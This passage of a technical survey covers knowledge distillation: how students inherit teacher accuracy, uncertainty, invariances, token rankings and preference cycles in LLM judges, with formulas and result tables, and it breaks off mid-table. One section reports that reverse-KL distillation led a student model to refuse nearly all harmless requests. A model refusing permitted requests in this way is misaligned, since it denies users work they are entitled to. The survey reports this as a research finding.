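When students had the same architecture as their teacher, their gains in accuracy were strongly correlated with their gains in agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit accompanies greater similarity to the teacher, and they revise the earlier view of Stanton and colleagues. Some of this correlation is expected, since a student that gets many more answers right must also agree more often with an accurate teacher.

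The two studies are compatible because Ramesh and colleagues compared students of different sizes, which had different amounts left to learn, while Lanzillotta and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed the data. Neither result allows a developer to infer fidelity from accuracy alone. The second study suggests that soft labels are most useful when a developer has only a few comparisons, because replacing them with the teacher's top choice reduced the gains, especially in the smallest datasets.

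The image results may not carry over fully to language. Lanzillotta and colleagues also compared the internal features of students and teachers. Compared with training without distillation, distillation made these features more similar in image classifiers but often less similar in language models trained on books.

### How chance affects what the student learns

Students of the same teacher can also differ from one another. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distinguish the variation between separately trained students from the variation in one student's answers. Ideally, the students would not differ from one another, and each student's answers would vary as much as the teacher's.

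In linear regression, the variance between students is proportional to the variance of the random noise in the teacher's answers, and averaging k answers to each question divides both by k. Because of this variance, two training runs of a student that scores each option can rank nearly tied options differently, even if each run produces a perfectly transitive model.

One set of language-model experiments distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. Ten students each learned from one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's, as expected when a single example stands for a range of possible answers. For preferences, the corresponding loss would be the margins, meaning how strongly the teacher prefers one option to another.

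In another experiment in the same paper, however, twenty students started from the same weights and learned from the same answers, and their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. Cui and Pei consider the difference negligible. In simpler classification tasks, students trained only on the teacher's top choices were about as uncertain as the teacher. So training on single answers doesn't always make a student overconfident.

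Students trained on more answers per question came closer to the teacher's pattern of variation, but the match was still weak. The R² between the teacher's noise and the student's, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.071 with one answer and 0.138 with five. It was highest, at 0.152, when the training targets also combined the teacher's and student's answers, giving more weight to whichever varied less. A student fine-tuned directly, without distillation, had about the same R², at 0.151.

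Small random changes to DistilGPT2's weights before distillation made the students less similar to the teacher and to each other. A developer who finds a preference cycle in one student should therefore train several before attributing it to the teacher.

### Properties that span several inputs

All these measures of fidelity compare student and teacher on one input at a time, but consistency depends on a model's responses to several. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a student can pick up a property that spans several inputs from its teacher without being trained on it.

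They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise objects in photos whose brightness, contrast, saturation and hue they varied at random, so that it learned to ignore such changes. They then distilled it into a ResNet-18 using photos without these variations. For 50,000 test photos, they measured how often each model gave a photo and a recoloured copy the same label:

- teacher: 92.5%
- student trained without a teacher: 71.3%
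- student distilled with the KL loss: 82.1%

The distilled student made up about half the difference, although it was never trained on the teacher's responses to recoloured photos. When Ojha and colleagues used a teacher without the colour training, the distilled student scored much lower. The improvement therefore came largely from the first teacher's insensitivity to colour, not from distillation in general.

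Ojha and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier. From a label, the student can learn only which side of the boundary an example is on, and many boundaries fit the same labels. The teacher's score also indicates how far the example is from the boundary. With m features, the teacher's scores on m + 1 linearly independent examples determine its weights, and therefore its response to every other input.

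The same argument works for a simple judge. Suppose its log-odds for the first reply are a weighted sum of m features of each reply, with separate weights for the first and second replies, plus a constant. The judge then has 2m + 1 unknown parameters. In a consistent teacher, the second set of weights is the negative of the first and the constant is zero, so the log-odds are the difference between two scores. A student of the same form that matches the teacher's log-odds on 2m + 1 linearly independent pairs must have the same weights and constant. With ten features, 21 such pairs are enough to make the student transitive and order-consistent on every pair, including unseen ones. If the student is trained only on which reply won, many other weights also fit, including some that favour the reply shown first.

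Insensitivity to colour is the nearest analogue to order consistency. Both require a model to give the same answer after a change that shouldn't matter, and the loss doesn't directly reward either. Transitivity is less similar, because a network can ignore colour or position by discarding one piece of information, whereas transitivity requires its verdicts on three different pairs to fit a single ranking. Closing half the gap may also help less with transitivity, since one wrong verdict can create several cycles.

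The teacher's training also limits the comparison. Ojha and colleagues deliberately trained their teacher to ignore colour, but a teacher's systematic contradictions could pass to students in the same way. In another of their experiments, a teacher that classified faces by gender was less accurate for one racial group. Without distillation, the student would have been about equally accurate across groups. Distillation improved its accuracy, but by less for that group.

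Transfer was also weaker between unlike architectures. Ojha and colleagues altered images to fool the teacher. When a ResNet-50 taught a ResNet-18, these images fooled the student 48–52% of the time, depending on the distillation method, compared with 44.2% for a student trained without a teacher. When the teacher was a transformer, distillation did not clearly change how often a ResNet-18 was fooled. The insensitivity to colour also transferred only slightly from a transformer. Differences in architecture may matter less for language models, since teacher and student are usually both transformers.

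Transfer from teacher to student is easy to miss on ordinary test data. Distillation barely changed how often the student agreed with the teacher on photos like those used in training, but some methods raised agreement from 12% to at least 30% on images reduced to their edges. Researchers looking for inherited preferences should therefore include comparisons on which the teacher and an independently trained student would disagree.

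### What a headline score leaves unmeasured

Wang objects to the "retention assumption", the paper's term for the idea that a student that matches its teacher's headline score also has the teacher's underlying abilities. Models with equal scores can still fail on different inputs, express different levels of confidence or respond differently to changes in wording.

The closest example to a test of consistency is a 2025 study of code models by Awal, Rochan and Roy. They used metamorphic testing, which changes a program in ways that should not affect its behaviour or the model's answer. According to Wang's account, this revealed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between students and teachers that accuracy-based evaluation missed. Under adversarial attacks, the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than the teachers'. Both figures are maxima, so they do not describe a typical student.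 Swapping two replies in a prompt is a test of the same kind, and measuring a judge's accuracy with the replies in one fixed order could miss a similar discrepancy.

Wang also sorts 50 papers by whether they report what students retain or what they lose. Most of the reported losses come from specialised studies of topics such as privacy or robustness, and ordinary distillation papers have no common rule for reporting them. Wang chose the papers as representative examples, not as a systematic survey, so the list cannot show how often distillation causes a given loss.

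Wang derives nine kinds of loss from this literature. They concern probabilities, internal representations, the limits of a model's abilities, privacy, calibration, reasoning processes, use of sources, safety boundaries and diversity. Wang doesn't name preference consistency, transitivity or ranking in any of them. The closest are the entry on probabilities, which covers margins, and the one on representations, which includes insensitivity to irrelevant changes. Wang's list of common uses for students doesn't include judging either.

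Wang's general definition of a loss can be extended to cover consistency. For an ability c, the loss is:

Δ_c = average over x of d_c(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x))

Here T is the teacher, S the student, x an input on which the ability matters, φ_c a measurement of the ability and d_c the difference between the two measurements. For order consistency, x must be a pair of replies shown in both orders, and φ_c records whether the verdict stayed the same. For transitivity, x must be a set of at least three replies, with a verdict on every pair. A student that avoids a cycle in its teacher's preferences also adds to Δ_c, so the developer has to decide whether each difference is a loss or an intended correction. Under Wang's proposal, developers would report this distinction.

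## Training on the teacher's ranking instead of its probabilities

Students seldom match their teachers' probabilities exactly, even when both have the same architecture. A developer who cares only about the teacher's ranking can train the student on that ranking without constraining the margins between the student's scores. Researchers have proposed several such losses, which differ in how much information from the teacher's scores they use.

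### From probabilities to pure order

The table uses the earlier example of a teacher that gives three replies the logits 4, 2 and 1, or probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. It shows how far a student's scores can differ from the teacher's and still count as a perfect match.

| What the loss compares | What the student can change freely | Example of a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (KL divergence) | A constant added to every logit | Logits of 14, 12 and 11 |
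| Correlation between probabilities | Also the spread of the probabilities around their average | Probabilities of 59%, 22% and 19% |
| Order alone | Anything that keeps the order | Logits of 9, 8.9 and 0 |

Huang, You and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher*, proposed a correlation loss called DIST for image classifiers. They argued that exact matching asks too much of a small student, and that "what we really care about is preserving the preference" of the teacher, meaning the relative ranks of its predictions. The main term is one minus the Pearson correlation between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

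L = 1 − Σ_i (p_i − p̄)(q_i − q̄) / √[Σ_i (p_i − p̄)² · Σ_i (q_i − q̄)²]

Here p̄ and q̄ are the average probabilities. A high correlation doesn't guarantee the same order, because the largest probabilities dominate it. A student that swaps the second and third replies in the example still has a correlation of 0.987 with its teacher. With two options, the correlation is always +1 or −1, because two points lie on a line. The loss is then higher for a wrong verdict, but its gradient is zero, so it can't correct the student.

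DIST improved accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. An 18-layer student, trained separately with four teachers of different sizes, reached 71.1–71.4% with standard distillation and 72.1–72.2% with DIST. When Huang and colleagues used a more intensive training recipe, the same student reached 73.4% without a teacher. Standard distillation lowered that to 72.6%, while DIST raised it to 74.5%. These figures don't measure how well the student reproduced the teacher's ranking.

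Rank correlations remove the influence of the largest probabilities. *Efficient and Robust Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher* (2024) uses Spearman's coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_i d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between option i's ranks in the two models and n is the number of options. For the student that swaps the second and third replies, ρ is only 0.5.

Kendall's τ instead counts pairs. It is the number of pairs that the two models order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total. This count changes only when a pair flips, so it has no useful gradient. Guan and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth approximation:

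L = −[2 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} tanh(k(v_i − v_j)) · tanh(k(z_i − z_j))

Here v_i and z_i are the teacher's and student's logits, N is the number of options and k sets how sharply the function switches between −1 and +1. The approximation still depends partly on the teacher's margins. With k = 1, a near-tie of 0.1 logits in the teacher gets about a tenth of the weight of a 2-logit margin. The correction also shrinks when the student is confidently wrong. A pair that the student reverses by 3 logits gets about 1% of the correction that a pair it scores equally gets.

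This may be one reason to combine the ranking loss with other losses, as Guan and colleagues did with the KL divergence and a loss on the correct labels. Adding the ranking loss to standard distillation raised accuracy on photos in 100 classes by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points across five pairs of different architectures.

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. Bassam and colleagues turned it into a distillation loss:

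L = Σ_k p_(k) · [−z_(k) + log Σ_{l≥k} exp(z_(l))]

The subscript (k) marks the option in position k of the target ranking, and p_(k) is the teacher's probability for it. In the example, the choice of the first reply has a weight of 0.844 and the choice between the other two has 0.114, so the teacher's confidence still determines how much each mistake counts. The target ranking also puts the correct label first, even if the teacher prefers something else. If human verdicts serve as the correct labels, the student learns to rank the human favourite first and the rest in the teacher's order. On ImageNet, this loss beat standard distillation by an average of 1.04 percentage points and DIST by 0.42 when teacher and student were from the same architecture family.

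The adjacent-pair loss uses nothing but order. It takes the teacher's K most likely options and compares each with the next:

L = −[1 / (K − 1)] · Σ_i log σ(z_(i) − z_(i+1))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Since every option has a single logit, getting all K − 1 neighbouring pairs right fixes the whole order. Unlike the smoothed Kendall loss, this one corrects confident mistakes most strongly. It always rewards a wider margin, however, so the student's final confidence depends on when training stops.

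For a judge that chooses between two replies, the adjacent-pair loss becomes −log σ(z_A − z_B) whenever the teacher prefers A, which is the same as ordinary training on the teacher's top answer. Order-only training therefore adds information beyond the top answer only when the teacher ranks at least three options in one prompt.

### Order-only training of language models

*Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (Han, Wu and Huang, 2026) tests whether the teacher's ranking of tokens is enough to train a language model, using six teacher-student pairs from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The student wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and at each token the teacher ranked its own eight most likely next tokens. One version of each student learned only this ranking, through the adjacent-pair loss. The other learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the same eight tokens by minimising the Jensen-Shannon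 divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two models' distributions from the average of their two distributions.

The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the 2025 HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 12 attempts at each problem.

| Teacher → student (parameters) | Student before training | Trained on probabilities | Trained on order |
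|---|---|---|---|
| 14B → 8B | 62.2 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| 14B → 4B | 61.5 | 60.9 | 63.2 |
| 8B → 4B | 61.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 |
| 14B → 1.7B | 37.7 | 39.1 | 39.4 |
| 8B → 1.7B | 37.7 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| 4B → 1.7B | 37.7 | 38.0 | 40.9 |

Order-only training scored higher in every pair, by up to 2.9 percentage points. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 64 times, but that figure assumes the pairs are independent, and they share models. The gain was only 0.3 points when the 14B model taught the 1.7B model. With 30 problems in each test, that is four more correct answers out of 1,080. Han and colleagues suggest that even the ranking of a much larger teacher is hard for a very small student to reproduce. They trained each student only once per method, so differences of this size could be noise.

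They also measured how closely the 1.7B student followed the 8B teacher. The order-trained student was further from the teacher's probabilities throughout training, and the distance grew. Yet it ended with a clearly higher Kendall's τ on the teacher's top eight tokens, and its top eight included more of the teacher's. This is the experiment's most important result for preferences because it shows that a trained language model can move away from its teacher's probabilities and towards its teacher's ranking, which Guan and colleagues had illustrated with a hypothetical case.

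The improvement was mostly in the ranking of tokens below first place. Both students matched the teacher's most likely token about equally often. A better ranking of the remaining tokens would make no difference for a judge that gives only its top verdict, but it could matter for a system that samples many answers, since lower-ranked tokens then appear too.

Order-only training also removes the need to choose a teacher temperature, since temperature doesn't change the teacher's ranking. The probability-matching student's results depended on that choice. In runs of only three training steps, the best temperature was 0.25 for one pair of models and 2 for two others. When the 8B model taught the 4B model, the student scored 44.7% on HMMT at a temperature of 1 and 38.3% at 8. With the 14B teacher, a 0.6B student's score fell from 11.9% to 1.1%. The main comparison used a temperature of 1 for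 every pair, so tuning might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

Han and colleagues trained and tested only on math problems. They did not examine open-ended writing or alignment, where a student's preferences among acceptable answers matter more.

### Whether order explains the gain

Part of the gain may come from the choice of comparison. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) proved in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that the gradient of the Jensen-Shannon divergence can almost vanish while student and teacher are still far apart. The same is true of the reverse KL divergence. With the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), the absolute values of the gradients on the logits add up to twice the total variation distance between the two models, so the gradients vanish only when the models match.

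Suppose the teacher gives one token 60% and the only other token 40%, while the student gives them 0.1% and 99.9%. The gradient on the first token's logit has a size of about 0.6 with forward KL, 0.003 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and almost 1 with the adjacent-pair loss (before averaging over pairs). Han and colleagues contrast their loss with probability matching, whose gradient they give as q − p, the student's probability minus the teacher's. But this is the gradient of forward KL, which they did not test. Their students trained on the teacher's ranking may have learned better partly because the ranking loss corrects such mistakes more strongly.

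Strauss and colleagues confirmed the effect in an experiment using programming interfaces released after the student model. Students quickly learned to name the right interface when trained with forward KL or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, but learned much more slowly with reverse KL alone or the Jensen-Shannon divergence. When a student was already fairly competent, however, reverse KL matched or outperformed forward KL. The Qwen3 students could already solve many of the mathematics problems, so vanishing gradients may have held them back less.

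How the comparison student handled tokens outside the top eight could also matter. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) corrects the bias that arises when reverse-KL training rescales both models' probabilities over a short list of tokens. Its method leaves the listed probabilities unscaled and adds a term whenever the student's sampled token falls outside the list, so the average gradient equals the full-vocabulary gradient.

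On seven mathematics tests, the correction raised the average from 40.7% to 45.1% for a 4B student and from 24.8% to 28.9% for a 1.7B student. These gains are larger than those from order-only training, though the models and tests were different. Like the uncorrected method, the adjacent-pair loss ignores tokens outside the list, so a student could rank the eight listed tokens perfectly and still put a ninth above them all. The unlisted tokens therefore don't explain why order-only training scored higher, but better probability matching might have closed the gap.

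Two other results favour the explanation that order itself helps. First, for the 8B teacher and 1.7B student, Han and colleagues tried three other losses that use only the teacher's order, and all beat probability matching, by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Second, larger updates don't explain every gain. Order-only training moved the 1.7B student several times further from its starting point than probability matching did, but it moved the 4B student about equally far and still improved its score by about 2 points. An experiment with a forward KL student, tuned for temperature, would help show how much of the gain comes from the order and how much from a weak baseline.

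### Ranking whole responses

A preference between two complete answers is closer to what users care about than an order over next tokens. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, developed preference-aligned distillation, which trains on rankings of complete responses. The student writes four responses to a prompt, and each model scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

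r(y) = (1 / |y|) · log P(y | prompt)

where |y| is the number of tokens in response y. A common phrase can get a high score merely because it is common, so the teacher also sees the four responses as a multiple-choice question. Its final score gives 80% of the weight to the log-probability of choosing that response and 20% to r(y).

The Plackett-Luce model then turns the teacher's and student's scores into probabilities for all 24 rankings, and training minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. These probabilities depend on only three score differences, so a student that matches them perfectly reproduces the teacher's score differences as well as its order. In a second version, the student learns only the teacher's best ranking.

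The margins helped here. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student, the student's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 39.5% to 46.1% with the single ranking and to 49.6% with the full distribution. With Llama models, it rose from 27.8% to 32.7% with the single ranking and to 33.6% with the full distribution. These length-adjusted win rates don't measure whether the student ranks responses as its teacher does.

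The teacher's multiple-choice answers made a larger difference than the margins. Without those answers, the Gemma student scored only 40.4% with the single ranking and 41.6% with the full distribution. A teacher's token probabilities and its explicit choices can therefore imply different preferences over the same responses, so a developer has to decide which the student should learn.

This result is compatible with the one on mathematics. Four responses from the same student may be close in quality, and the margins then help separate real preferences from near-ties. The two experiments also differ in models, tasks and the objects ranked, so neither establishes a general advantage for training on rankings or on probabilities.

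Matching whole responses can also reverse a preference. Strauss and colleagues analysed training that minimises the reverse KL divergence over complete outputs, and showed that it favours tokens after which student and teacher already agree. At each step, the student in effect learns from an altered teacher whose probabilities are proportional to

P_teacher(token) · exp(−D(token))

where D is the divergence between the two models' continuations after that token. Suppose the teacher answers a harmless request 82.5% of the time and refuses 17.5% of the time. If the models' continuations diverge by 5 nats for answers and 0.5 for refusals, the altered teacher refuses 95% of the time.

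Something similar happened in practice with an 8B teacher that refused 17.5% of harmless requests. Its 1.7B student learned to refuse nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once one begins, the teacher and student soon predict the same continuation. Students trained to match the teacher token by token moved towards the teacher's refusal rate.

### When a projected copy learns the ranking

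Some methods match the models' internal features, the lists of numbers each model uses to compute its outputs. The student usually has fewer features than its teacher, so a component called a projector converts them to the teacher's size during training. Because the developer discards the projector afterwards, the projected features can have the teacher's ranking even if the student doesn't.

*Preference-Consistent Knowledge Distillation for Recommender System* (Zhu and Zhang, 2023) measured this in models that recommend items to users. These models score each user-item pair from the features of both, often by multiplying matching features and adding the results. Suppose a user has the features (1, 1), item A has (2, 0) and item B has (0, 1.5). The student scores A at 2 and B at 1.5. If the projector doubles the second feature of the user and of each item, A still scores 2 but B scores 6,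 which reverses the preference.

Zhu and Zhang compared the order of item pairs before and after the projector, using two kinds of recommender on two datasets. The order differed for almost half the pairs at the start of training, about 20% at the lowest point, and about 25% at the end. It differed most often for items with similar scores, but even among the fifth of items that the student ranked highest, it differed for about 30% of pairs.

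Zhu and Zhang call this "preference inconsistency", but it is a disagreement between two sets of scores, each of which is transitive. It doesn't measure how often the student disagrees with its teacher, but it means that a close match between projected and teacher features is weak evidence about the student's own ranking.

To reduce the problem, they added a loss that makes the projector keep the student's order. On one dataset, the share of relevant items in the top ten recommendations rose from 2.14% to 2.40%, compared with 2.83% for the teacher. Training the student's outputs on the teacher's ranking reduced the disagreement much less, because it constrains the projector only indirectly.

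### From token order to consistent preferences

A ranking of next tokens includes many comparisons that have nothing to do with preferences between outcomes. Suppose a judge answers "A" or "B", and these two tokens hold nearly all the teacher's probability. The other six tokens in its top eight are mostly unusual ways to begin a reply. The adjacent-pair loss weights all seven neighbouring comparisons equally, so the comparison between "A" and "B" gets only one seventh of the weight. KL divergence at temperature 1 would give it almost all the weight.

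For longer answers, a student can rank the tokens in the same order as the teacher at every step and still prefer a different answer. Changing the temperature can likewise reorder whole answers without reordering the tokens at any step.

These losses, like the standard one, don't make a student's answers to separate prompts agree with one another, so a student trained on the teacher's ranking can copy a pairwise teacher's preference cycles. DIST has a second term that spans several inputs by correlating the two models' probabilities for a given label across a batch. But this term still measures how well the student matches the teacher, so a student that reproduces a cyclic teacher's probabilities gets a perfect score on it too.

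Training only on order can make contradictions harder to resolve. Suppose a teacher chooses A over B with probability 90% when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. Averaging these gives A a 65% chance, which a scoring student can learn. If the developer keeps only the order from each prompt, one prompt ranks A first and the other ranks B first, so the scoring student learns to score them equally. A developer correcting for position bias should therefore average the teacher's probabilities before turning them into a ranking.

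## Whether student judges inherit transitivity

A pairwise student judge may copy its teacher's preference cycles, average them out or add cycles of its own. In the most direct test, Yu, Liu and colleagues (*ELSPR*, 2025) trained a small judge on a large judge's verdicts and then gave both models the same comparisons.

### A teacher and its student on the same comparisons

The teacher was Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, and the student was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues took questions from the five datasets that make up AlpacaEval, with replies from 21 language models. The teacher compared the replies of 14 of these models in pairs, writing a brief explanation before each verdict, and the student was trained on the results. The teacher gave a single answer to each prompt, so the student did not receive the teacher's probabilities. The test used the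 replies of the other seven models, which form 21 pairs per question, and each judge compared every pair in both orders.

If a judge's verdict changed with the order of the two replies, Yu and colleagues counted the pair as a tie. They then drew an arrow from the loser to the winner of each comparison, or arrows in both directions for a tie. A reply counts as part of a cycle if it belongs to a group of three or more replies in which following the arrows can lead from any reply to any other, unless every pair in the group is tied. The final score is the share of replies that are part of a cycle.

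This score is usually much higher than the share of cyclic triples. Suppose a judge ranks seven replies consistently, except that it prefers the lowest-ranked reply to the top-ranked one. Only five of the 35 triples (14%) are cyclic, but the score is 100% because the arrows now connect all seven replies in a loop. A tie between the top and bottom replies has the same effect. A judge that answers at random scores nearly 100%, while one that always picks the reply shown first scores zero because all its pairs are ties.

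The score can also be high for a judge with a sensible ranking. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000, so it was probably indifferent between the car and $3,000. Suppose it was also indifferent between the car and $3,500, but preferred $3,500 to $3,000. All three options would then count as part of a cycle, although a single ranking with two near-ties explains every choice. The scores below are therefore useful for comparing judges, but they can't be compared with the cycle rates of 4.0–8.5% that Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo.

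| Judge | Replies in a cycle, range over the five datasets | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 78.9–83.4% | 81.5% |
| Teacher | 63.7–75.4% | 68.0% |
| Student trained on all verdicts | 55.8–64.3% | 59.9% |
| Student trained on a random 80% of verdicts | 57.1–63.6% | 60.1% |
| Student trained on verdicts with cycles removed | 43.9–49.0% | 46.7% |

Training on the teacher's verdicts made the students much more consistent, but they still scored lower than the teacher on all five datasets. The students had an advantage because they had trained on the same questions with different replies, so Yu and colleagues also tested each student on the other datasets. There, the students averaged 65.4%, slightly below the teacher's 68.0%, and scored lower in 15 of 20 combinations of training and test data.

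The student's lead disappeared when the prompt allowed judges to declare a tie. With that prompt, the student scored higher than the teacher on four of the five datasets, averaging 78.5% against 76.6%. Yu and colleagues also measured structural entropy, which falls as a judge's verdicts approach a single ranking. Student and teacher had almost equal structural entropy across all the test sets, at 0.811 and 0.810. Overall, the student was about as inconsistent as its teacher, and any advantage was small and depended on the prompt.

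### What removing the cycles changed

To remove contradictions from the training data, Yu and colleagues ranked the replies within each cyclic group by their number of wins. They then deleted every verdict that disagreed with this ranking, about a fifth of the data. Students trained on the remaining verdicts, which contained no cycles, averaged 50.50% across all the test sets, compared with 64.28% for students trained on all the verdicts.

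This comparison is the best evidence that contradictions in a teacher's verdicts affect its student. The teacher, the student's starting weights and the questions stayed the same, and only the selection of verdicts changed. Deleting a random fifth of the data had almost no effect, so less data does not explain the improvement.

The result was similar for a student from another developer, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It scored 70.3% before training, slightly worse than the teacher. Training on all the verdicts lowered this to 60.6%, and training on the verdicts without cycles lowered it to 48.1%.

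It is less clear which kind of consistency improved. When the teacher's verdict on a pair depended on the order of presentation, at least one of its two verdicts disagreed with the final ranking, so the cleaning also removed many signs of position bias. A student that learned to ignore position would have fewer ties and therefore a lower score, even if it reversed as many preferences as before. Yu and colleagues did not report order consistency separately. Measuring cycles after averaging each judge's probabilities over both orders would help separate the two effects.

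Removing the cycles hardly changed how often the students agreed with people. Average agreement rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, and none of the five students improved by more than 1.2 percentage points. The teacher agreed with people 68.9% of the time, and people agreed with one another 65.7%. A judge's verdicts can therefore become much more consistent without becoming noticeably closer to human preferences.

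### Whether student and teacher share the same cycles

Yu and colleagues suspect that distillation passes a teacher's contradictions on to its student, and that released judges trained on other models' verdicts have inherited some contradictions from those models. They tested one of these judges, Auto-J, which scored 56.6%, but did not test the model that supplied its training verdicts.

Similar scores don't establish inheritance, because a student could have as many cycles as its teacher but among different replies. Yu and colleagues reported only the total for each judge, not whether the student's cycles involved the same replies as the teacher's. If 68% of replies belong to a cycle in the teacher's verdicts and 60% in the student's, about 41% would belong to a cycle in both by chance.

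A larger overlap between the teacher's cycles and the student's would still need a control. Yu and colleagues suggest that cycles tend to arise when replies are close in quality or when each is best in a different respect, such as rigour, vividness or richness. Such replies could produce cycles in any judge, so the overlap would show that the student had copied specific cycles only if it were greater than the overlap between the teacher and a student of some other model.

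Training would tend to average out the teacher's partly random errors on replies that are about equally good, but a student could learn the teacher's systematic trade-offs between qualities.

The students also produced cycles that did not come from the data. Those trained without any contradictory verdicts still scored 44–49% on questions they had seen in training. With seven replies, a few mistakes per question are enough to produce such a score.

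### Students more consistent than their labels

Liu and colleagues reversed 10% of human verdicts on summaries, and their experiment shows more clearly that a model can become more consistent than its training data. The labels came from people rather than a teacher model, but the training was the same as for a student that learns from a teacher's verdicts.

To repair the labels, Liu and colleagues scored each summary by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing by its number of comparisons. They ranked the summaries by this score and generated new comparisons from the ranking. A further version added questions about which summary was worse. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B in percent.

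| Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Order consistency | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Labels with 10% reversed | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired labels | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired labels and "worse" questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

The noisy labels themselves were free of cycles in only 87.6% of sets. The true difference from the model is probably larger, because the model had to judge every pair while people had compared only some of them, and a missing comparison cannot complete a cycle.

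Order consistency also rose sharply with the noisy labels, even though each pair was labeled in only one order. If the better summary comes first about half the time, position doesn't help predict the label, so training doesn't teach the model to rely on it. By contrast, consistency under negation (between "better" and "worse") fell slightly until the training data included questions about which summary was worse, and then it rose by 27 percentage points. A developer who needs a judge to answer both kinds of question therefore has to train it on both.

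In a second set of runs, Liu and colleagues controlled for dataset size by training on a random sample of the repaired dataset that was as large as the noisy one. The share of sets without a cycle was 96.3%, compared with 92.4% for the noisy labels, and order consistency was 88.9%, compared with 79.6%. The extra data therefore can't explain the whole gain in consistency. Agreement with people, however, was lower, at 69.1% compared with 71.3%. In the first set of runs, order consistency with the noisy labels was 88.4% rather than 79.6%, so gaps of several points may partly reflect chance.

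The choice of ranking method mattered little. Liu and colleagues found no cycle in 98.6% of sets when they used Bradley-Terry scores and in 97.5% when they used win rates. The methods can differ when comparisons are missing. If people have only compared A with B and A with C, and preferred A both times, win rates leave B and C tied, but the other methods may rank one above the other without any evidence.

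Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real teacher. They took labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo's rankings of ten search results for each of 1,000 queries, and used 800 of the queries for training. Before training, the student had no cycle in 74.2% of sets of five. This rose to 86.7% after training on the noisy labels and 91.3% after training on the repaired labels.

The student trained on repaired labels agreed with only 75.0% of the labels on new queries. A student that reversed pairs at random would have no cycle in only 31% of sets of five, even if it agreed with a consistent ranking on 80% of pairs. This student's errors must therefore have been mostly consistent with one another. It had learned a fairly consistent ranking that differed from its teacher's, so it acquired consistency more completely than it acquired the teacher's preferences.

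### Right answers that depend on the order

A student can also become much more accurate without becoming less sensitive to the order of the options. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge the decisions of AI coding agents. Each question describes a task, the agent's work so far and two possible next steps. The correct answer is the step that led to the better outcome in recorded attempts at the task.

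The teacher and student were the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, but only the teacher's prompt included the correct answer. Pan and colleagues kept 639 samples of the teacher's reasoning that were complete and long enough, and all but one ended in the correct choice. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the reasoning and the final answer. It saw each question in both orders during training. A short final stage then trained the student on the correct answers, so the improvement did not come from distillation alone.

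Pan and colleagues tested the student on 390 questions, always from tasks it had not trained on. Its average accuracy over the two orders was 62.4%, up from 42.7% before training. It gave the right answer in both orders for 47.9% of questions, up from 30.0%. The full breakdown follows from these figures:

| Result on a question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 30.0% | 47.9% |
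| Right in one order only | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Wrong in both orders | 44.6% | 23.1% |

Training roughly halved the share of questions the model got wrong in both orders, but the share it got right in only one order rose slightly. Some of those one-order cases may not be reversals, because Pan and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if they could not read a choice from it. Even so, the student was clearly far less consistent across orders than its teacher. The teacher was consistent because it had the answer, while the student had to work out the better step without it.

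Combining the two orders recovered much of the lost accuracy. Pan and colleagues added the student's log-odds for each option over both orders and chose the option with the higher total. This gave the right answer for 73.6% of questions, compared with 53.1% for the model before training. The student had often learned which step was better even when one of its two answers was wrong. Each question had only two options, so the experiment could not test transitivity.

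### Turning pairwise verdicts into scores

Search engines need to rank many documents quickly, which makes pairwise judges impractical. Ranking 100 documents by comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900 prompts, while a scoring model needs only 100. Researchers have therefore distilled pairwise judges into scoring models. Because these students give each document a single score, their rankings can't contain cycles, but how much of the teacher's ranking ability they keep is an open question.

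*Instruction Distillation Makes Large Language Models Efficient Zero-shot Rankers* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the language model FLAN-T5 as both teacher and student. The teacher compared pairs of passages for 10,000 search queries. Sun and colleagues ranked the passages by number of wins and trained the student to give higher scores to higher-ranked passages. The table shows results on a 2019 benchmark, measured by nDCG@10, which scores the order of the top ten results against human relevance ratings, with a maximum of 100.

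| Parameters | Scores before training | Pairwise teacher | Scoring student |
|---|---|---|---|
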